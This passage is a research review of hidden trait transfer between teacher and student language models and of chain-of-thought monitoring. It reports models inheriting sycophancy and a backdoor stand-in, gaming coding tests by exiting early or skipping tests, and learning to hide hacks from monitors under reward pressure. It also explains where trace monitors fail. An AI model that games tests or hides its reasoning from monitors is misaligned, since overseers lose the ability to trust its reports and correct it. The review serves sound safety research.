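Across 54 kinds of noise, this number had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the student's later accuracy at recognising digits. For noise made of fine detail, the calculation predicted an accuracy of 81.5 per cent and the student reached 82.5, although Madl had expected such noise to transfer little.

The same audit was unreliable for language models. Madl trained teachers to give one word, such as "seven", a high probability, and trained students to match the teacher's probabilities for every other word. The students' probability for "seven" still rose from less than 0.0001 to about 0.5 in Pythia and 0.6 in Qwen. This happened because of token entanglement, in which training the teacher on "seven" also raised its probabilities for words with similar output vectors, such as "eight" and "nine". Models trained separately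 on similar text develop similar relations between words, so the preference passed just as well to a student from a different base model. In Qwen, coverage was no better than chance at predicting which words would transfer.

An audit after training works well for these traits. Madl compared each student's word probabilities with those of students that had no trait. In all 32 students of each family, the favoured word was among the five with the most unusual increase in probability. In Pythia, removing the overlap between that word's output vector and those of its neighbours then reduced the word's probability from about 0.5 to below 0.001 and left predictions on ordinary text unchanged.

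Banning words from the training signal is less effective. Madl excluded a public list of 403 offensive terms, then tested five of those terms whose close neighbours were mostly missing from the list. All five still became at least a thousand times as likely as before.

Sycophancy, here a tendency to agree with users' false claims, was much harder to audit. Madl made a sycophantic teacher from Gemma-3-1B and trained students to match its probabilities on prompts that contained claims, leaving out the words that signal agreement or correction. The students still acquired 63 per cent of the teacher's effect. Also leaving out similar words reduced this only to 59 per cent. Combining a student's internal layers with the original model's output vectors preserved the sycophancy, but the opposite combination did not.

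The scan for unusual words detected a change in these students, but editing the words it flagged did not reduce the sycophancy. Madl then tested a harmless stand-in for a backdoor, in which a secret phrase made a model accept requests it normally refused. Students inherited this behavior almost completely. All four kinds of audit failed against it: the check before training, the scan with its edit, a search for prompts that would make the model comply, and a general change to the output vectors.

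These results do not rule out an effective audit. The models were small, and the sycophancy tests used only about 20 facts. The training prompts also contained the claims that trigger sycophancy, so the experiment did not test transfer through unrelated data. But gaming tests and skipping checks are ways of acting in particular situations, so they are more like sycophancy than a raised probability for one word. The repair that works for single words would probably not help with them.

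Madl therefore recommends controlling the teacher and the training process, and *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests testing the teacher directly. This avoids having to find the trait in the data, but it requires access to the teacher and a test that brings the trait out.

### Later training

If neither an audit nor a filter finds the trait, later training might gradually remove it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed three lineages of models for ten generations. The first model in each lineage learned a trait from text about owls, and every later generation trained on numbers. A keyword search found the trait in 55.6 per cent of replies from the first generation trained on numbers and 21.1 per cent of those from the tenth. It found the trait in none of 300 replies from the original model.

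The trait faded more slowly inside the models than in their replies. In the tenth generation, the models' internal activity still showed 56 to 58 per cent of the first model's signal, but the trait appeared in only 18 to 25 per cent of replies. A developer who looked only at replies would overestimate how much of the trait had gone. However, training on the numbers did not target the models' liking for owls, so this experiment measures fading rather than correction. Tang and Yen tried correction with pairs of safe and unsafe answers, which narrowed the gap in caution between their students but did not close it.

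Later training can even bring out an influence that was not visible before. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) looks at what the optimiser keeps in memory. Adam keeps a running average of the gradients $g_t$,

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1 - \beta)\, g_t$$

and uses this average to update the weights. With the common setting $\beta = 0.9$, the average built up on the teacher's data keeps 90 per cent of its weight in the first update after a developer switches to clean data, 35 per cent in the tenth and about 0.5 per cent in the fiftieth. The study found that a teacher's influence could have no visible effect at the moment of the switch and still emerge during later training on data from elsewhere.

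Resetting the optimiser's state when the data changes should block this route, but it would not remove a trait already in the weights. The same paper cites earlier work in which material a model had apparently unlearned came back after harmless fine-tuning, and in which backdoors survived SFT, reinforcement learning and training against adversarial prompts. Researchers had designed those backdoors, which may last longer than a habit picked up by accident. Even so, a model that passes a test after correction may fail it after further training, so the developer would need to repeat the test after each round.

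## What a safety monitor can learn from reasoning

If an inherited trait survives both an audit and later training, a developer can still check the student's reasoning for signs of misconduct while the student works. Hidden transfer affects this monitoring differently than it does the screening of traces for training.

### Two uses of reading traces

Each use depends on its own premises:

| Use | Premise | What hidden transfer does to it |
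|---|---|---|
| Approving training data | A reader would notice any sign of the trait | Makes it useless where the text has no sign to notice |
| Approving training data | Text without such signs cannot pass on the trait | Contradicts it |
| Catching misconduct | The model writes about misconduct before committing it | Nothing, unless the inherited trait acts without a mention |
| Catching misconduct | The monitor understands what the model writes | Nothing, as long as the trace stays in ordinary language |
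| Catching misconduct | Someone can act on the warning in time | Nothing |

Even if a reader approves every reasoning trace in the training data, the trait can still pass to the model trained on it, either through the text or through a teacher's scores.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning during a task doesn't need to know where a disposition came from. Suppose training on lists of numbers taught a student model to game tests. On a hard coding problem, the student may still write that the tests use only three inputs and that it will return the expected value for each. A monitor can flag that sentence just as easily as if the training data had explicitly described cheating.

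Some inherited traits would leave less evidence in the reasoning for a monitor to read. A student model that tolerates injuries would probably mention the risk to pedestrians when it chooses delivery routes, because choosing the route is the task. A tendency to skip checks is harder to see, because a model that skips them seldom writes that it is doing so. The agents that learned to delete files had trained on plans of about a dozen words, which leave little room for a warning.

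### Why hard tasks leave a record

The main argument for monitoring comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. It gives two reasons why a trace may reveal what a model is doing. The model can't finish some tasks without writing down its reasoning, and on other tasks it tends to do so even though it doesn't need to.

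A transformer, the standard design for language models, has to write out long sequential computations because each of its layers can use only what lower layers have produced. If each layer counts as one step, a model with 60 layers can do at most 60 steps in sequence before it has to choose a token, even though it can look back at earlier tokens. Writing a token lengthens the sequence, because the token goes back in at the bottom layer and the model can build on it. With a trace of 1,000 tokens, the longest possible sequence is 60,000 steps, and a computation that long has to pass through the written text many times.

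Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the reasoning trace as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand the trace by default. The second conclusion is based on the observation that models learn from human text and so far tend to use words in the ordinary way, and does not follow from the architecture.

A student model that inherits a tendency towards sabotage would still have to work out how to do it and avoid detection. If that takes more consecutive steps than its layers can perform, some of the plan has to appear in the trace. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most serious risks require this kind of planning, but leave open whether all do.

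In practice, reading traces catches a good deal. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, watched an advanced OpenAI reasoning model during its reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The model had found two hacks that worked almost everywhere. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the test software skip them. A text search could find both hacks afterwards, so the researchers could count how many a GPT-4o monitor had caught:

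| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both hacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| The trace as well | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The improvement came with few extra false alarms. About 77 per cent of the flags raised with the trace matched one of the two hacks, compared with 81 per cent without it, and some of the remaining flags pointed to other kinds of cheating. The monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it watched. But the researchers could measure success only on hacks they already knew about. Ending a program early also takes little reasoning, so the model probably wrote about this hack out of habit, which training can change.

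A forum post, *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, replicates earlier work on this question using 11 models from six families. The replication measured how often a cue in the prompt swayed a model's answer, and how often models that followed the cue concealed doing so. Concealment occurred mostly on easy tasks, which supports the argument from necessity. But whether a model had to write out its reasoning depended on the model as well as the task, so a developer can't rely on results from someone else's model. The models also mentioned cues when they had no need to, and the post warns that this habit could vanish under training pressure.

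### How well models control their traces

A model that knows about the monitor might try to keep incriminating thoughts out of its trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) tests whether models can do this. It adds an instruction about the reasoning to problems from established benchmarks in science, general knowledge and coding. The model might have to reason only in lower-case letters, avoid certain words that the problem naturally calls for, or add a given word to every sentence. There are more than 13,000 such tasks, and a model's score is the share of its traces that follow the instruction.

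The 13 models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. Many wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction and kept breaking it, so they had understood it. Larger models did somewhat better, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning made control worse. One 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's score fell more than tenfold during training on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring their traces raised the scores only slightly. An automatic search found prompts that improved one kind of control, but the improvement carried over poorly to other kinds.

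These numbers are reassuring about deliberate concealment, but they may not hold for every developer's models. Cheng (2026) writes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its traces better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. OpenAI also points out that obeying an instruction about lower-case letters is only a stand-in for whether a model with bad aims could hide them.

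The test can also miss inherited traits, because it measures only whether a model can change its way of reasoning on request. A student that picked up a habit of leaving things out would do so by default, so it could score 0.1 per cent for control and still never mention its shortcuts. OpenAI says that low controllability does not guarantee a revealing trace, because training pressure on traces could also make them less revealing.

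### What a harmless-looking trace rules out

Korbak and colleagues warn against treating a clean trace as proof that a model is well behaved. When a task does not require written reasoning, the model can do the objectionable reasoning in its activations and write down only the harmless part. A hard task forces the model to write down some of its reasoning, but it can still leave out the incriminating part.

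*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility and coverage separately. A legible trace is easy to follow, but it may still lack coverage, meaning that it omits reasoning the answer depends on. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) examines what a developer would have to show before basing a formal safety argument on a model's traces. One requirement is evidence about what dangerous things the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

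Developers may also change the architecture so that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. In September 2026, news reports claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", which means running the same layers several times before choosing each token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, said this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, if true. During the dispute, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) noted that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the 2025 statement, which asks developers to publish evaluations of how well they can monitor their models.

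Pachocki replied that the longest sequence of steps in today's frontier models, including Astra, is at most twice as long as in GPT-4. *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (Lü, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that he accepted that monitoring was fragile and becoming harder, but did not blame changes in architecture. OpenAI has also said it is committed to keeping traces interpretable, according to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026). If the factor of two is right, the 60 unwritten steps in the earlier example become 120, still far fewer than 60,000. Long plans would still need the trace, but every increase in depth makes a few more kinds of misconduct possible without it.

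A small 2026 experiment looked for signals in traces that a reader would miss. Its forum post has the unwieldy title *prefilling an emergently misaligned model with reasoning traces that produced misaligned answers*. The model had become broadly misaligned through fine-tuning. The experimenter chose 300 questions to which it had given both an aligned and a misaligned answer, and kept the trace that had come before each. Each trace then went back into the model as the start of a new reply (a "prefill"), and the model completed the reply four times. For comparison, the model also received traces that it had written for other questions:

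| Trace supplied | Misaligned answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, had led to an aligned answer | 54.3% | 50.7–58.8% |
| Same question, had led to a misaligned answer | 65.2% | 62.1–68.3% |
| Other question, had led to an aligned answer | 70.1% | 67.1–73.1% |
| Other question, had led to a misaligned answer | 69.9% | 66.8–72.8% |
| Baseline | 55.3% | 52.9–57.6% |

For the same question, a trace that had led to a misaligned answer raised the rate by 10.9 percentage points, according to the post's table. The post gives about 8 per cent in its title and 7.9 in its text, and does not explain the discrepancy. In earlier work by the same experimenter, two text classifiers could barely distinguish the two kinds of trace. One was BERT, a small language model, and the other used only which words occurred.

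The effect may depend on what each trace means in relation to its question, which is a simpler explanation than misalignment carried below the meaning of the text. A trace about medicine might lean towards a dangerous dose, and one about money towards a reckless loan. A classifier trained across hundreds of questions would struggle to learn what counts as dangerous in each, but a capable language model might recognise it immediately from reading the question and trace together. The effect also disappeared when the trace came from another question, so the traces did not carry a general mark of misalignment. The experiment involved no training, so it does not show whether a student would acquire a trait from such traces.

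Even traces that had once led to aligned answers led to misaligned ones 54 per cent of the time. A monitor that read only the traces would therefore miss many misaligned answers, even if it perfectly separated these traces from those that had led to misaligned answers. In this model, much of what decided the answer happened after the trace or outside it, so a monitor would have to read the answers too.

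### When rewards reached the reasoning

In ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning, the reward depends on the result, so the model isn't penalized for writing that it intends to cheat. But it could be penalized if whatever assigns the reward can read the trace.

In an invented example, a model makes four attempts at a coding problem, scored as a group as in GRPO. One honest attempt fails and earns 0, and another succeeds and earns 1. A third hacks the tests and says so. It passes, but the grader reads the admission and cuts its reward to 0.2. The fourth uses the same hack without mentioning it and earns 1. The average reward is 0.55, so the advantages before scaling are −0.55, +0.45, −0.35 and +0.45. Training therefore discourages the admission and encourages the silent hack as much as the honest success.

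Baker and colleagues deliberately added a trace monitor to the reward for a less advanced model. After a little of this training, the model was more capable and hacked no more than before. After more of it, the model kept hacking, but its traces looked innocent. They recommend avoiding strong optimization pressure on the trace, even if the resulting model is somewhat less capable or costs more to run.

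Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, adds that the run was small and did not feed into any production model. Solution features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in open discussion.

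The 61 per cent figure measures how often hacking-related words appeared, not how many hacks the model mentioned. As a rough calculation, suppose the model hacked 100 times in a sample at the start of the run and 126 times in a sample of the same size at the end, in line with the 26 per cent rise. The hacks it mentioned would fall from 89 to 80, and those it did not mention would rise from 11 to 46. A developer who relied on the traces would see a modest improvement while the number of undetected hacks quadrupled.

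Anthropic's accidents affected models it released. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of its training. Anthropic had also trained Claude Opus 4 with exposed reasoning, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid this.

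Exposure means that the grader could see the trace, but it doesn't show that the grader penalized anything in it, and Redwood gives no before-and-after figures like Google's. Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write out noticeably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but doubts that accidental exposure is the main cause. Greenblatt thinks a more likely cause is that the models don't distinguish sharply between the trace and the answer, so training that polishes their answers also polishes their traces.

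Redwood argues that reading 100 random examples of what the grader received would probably have exposed the larger error. If 8 per cent of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all sound is $0.92^{100}$, or about one in 4,000. If only 0.01 per cent are faulty, the same check would find the fault only about 1 per cent of the time. For rare faults, Redwood suggests altering only the trace in an attempt and checking whether the reward changes.

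In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently having kept its own models' traces out of training. OpenAI then built a system to scan its past training runs and found that some graders had read the traces of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. Its investigation found no clear loss of monitorability. Access to the traces had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores. The models' results also stayed fairly constant on the tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, which measure how well an observer can predict a model's conduct from its reasoning. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no change.

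Redwood Research saw an early draft of OpenAI's findings and mostly agrees with them in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. It says the evidence removes about 80 per cent of the extra worry about deploying the affected models. The rest concerns effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree on 3 per cent of attempts anyway, so a 1 per cent effect from seeing the trace could go unnoticed. Redwood guesses that the training run used ten trillion tokens, and such an effect could still touch up to 1.5 billion of them.

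The review gives an example of damage that the score would miss. Suppose the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1 per cent of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marks down only those attempts. The grader scored about 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so it would penalise about 15 attempts in a million (the review says 150, apparently by mistake). The model could learn to stop mentioning those goals while its traces stayed the same in every other way. OpenAI had run experiments in which traces withstood more pressure than any released model had received, but those experiments tested other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Redwood estimates a chance of about 3 per cent that the accident suppressed signs of this kind.

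In that scenario, a monitor would probably still work, because the trace would still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. But the developer would lose evidence about the model's dispositions. That evidence matters when choosing a teacher model, because a model that never mentions a bad goal looks like a safe source of training data.

### Could later models inherit the silence?

Companies use older models to train newer ones, so a fault in one model's traces could outlast that model. Redwood raises this possibility in both posts. It notes that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on earlier models' outputs, and suspects this could harm monitoring more than the small amount of accidental grading did. Greenblatt adds that the examples that first teach a model to reason may include some where the writer had clearly worked something out without writing it down, and that this habit might spread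 widely.

A student could learn not to mention its hacks by imitating traces that go straight from the problem to a hack without comment. If teacher and student started from the same weights, the student could also pick up some of this habit from traces that contain no hacks, as the one-step theorem suggests.

Developers can also end up with traces that don't mention hacking because of how they filter training data. Filtering acts like a reward, so selecting data by what the traces say puts the same kind of pressure on them as Google's accident did. If a model like Google's at the end of that run produced 100 hacks, a filter that deletes every trace with an open mention of hacking would remove about 64 and leave 36. The only hacks in the student's training data would then be ones that a monitor can't detect from the trace. Korbak and colleagues and Baker and colleagues both warn of a similar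 but weaker pressure when developers use traces to find and fix flaws in their training environments. A filter that also checks the code would remove some of the 36, so developers who want a student's traces to reveal hacking have a reason to judge training data by actions at least as strictly as by words.

Neither of Redwood's posts reports a test of whether silence passes from teacher to student. The experiments described so far mostly measured how often students misbehaved, not how often they mentioned it. In the closest result, students trained on honest solutions picked up their teacher's talk about tests. If a student can learn to raise a subject from its teacher's traces, it can presumably learn to avoid one. In an informal update, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind also treats SFT as the source of many safety-relevant properties, which makes the idea more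 plausible but doesn't test it. A commenter on Redwood's review thought that SFT might teach a model to write presentable traces even when the teacher's own were frank, but was unsure how much this matters in practice.

A student model can probably inherit the habit of leaving reasoning out of its trace only up to a point. Redwood thinks that pressure on traces mostly changes a model's tendency to write down reasoning it could have left out, and does little to improve its ability to reason without writing. A student might therefore inherit a habit of not mentioning quick shortcuts, such as ending a program early, but it would still have to work through a long and difficult plan in its trace.

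Google's pair of runs would be a good starting point for an experiment. The models from the penalised run and the comparison run would solve the same problems, and researchers would keep only honest, correct solutions of similar length. They would then train a fresh copy of the starting model on each set. Both students would work in coding environments with flawed tests, where a program can identify every hack. The researchers would compare the share of hacks that each student does not mention, since the two might also differ in how often they hack. If the penalised model's student left a larger share unmentioned, it would have picked up that tendency from solutions that contained nothing to hide. Repeating the test with a student from another model family would show whether the tendency passes only between models that share starting weights.

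Developers could look for the same effect in their own models. OpenAI now publishes controllability and monitorability results for its new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. If developers measured each model before and after training it on an older model's traces, they could separate what it inherited from the effects of its own reinforcement learning.
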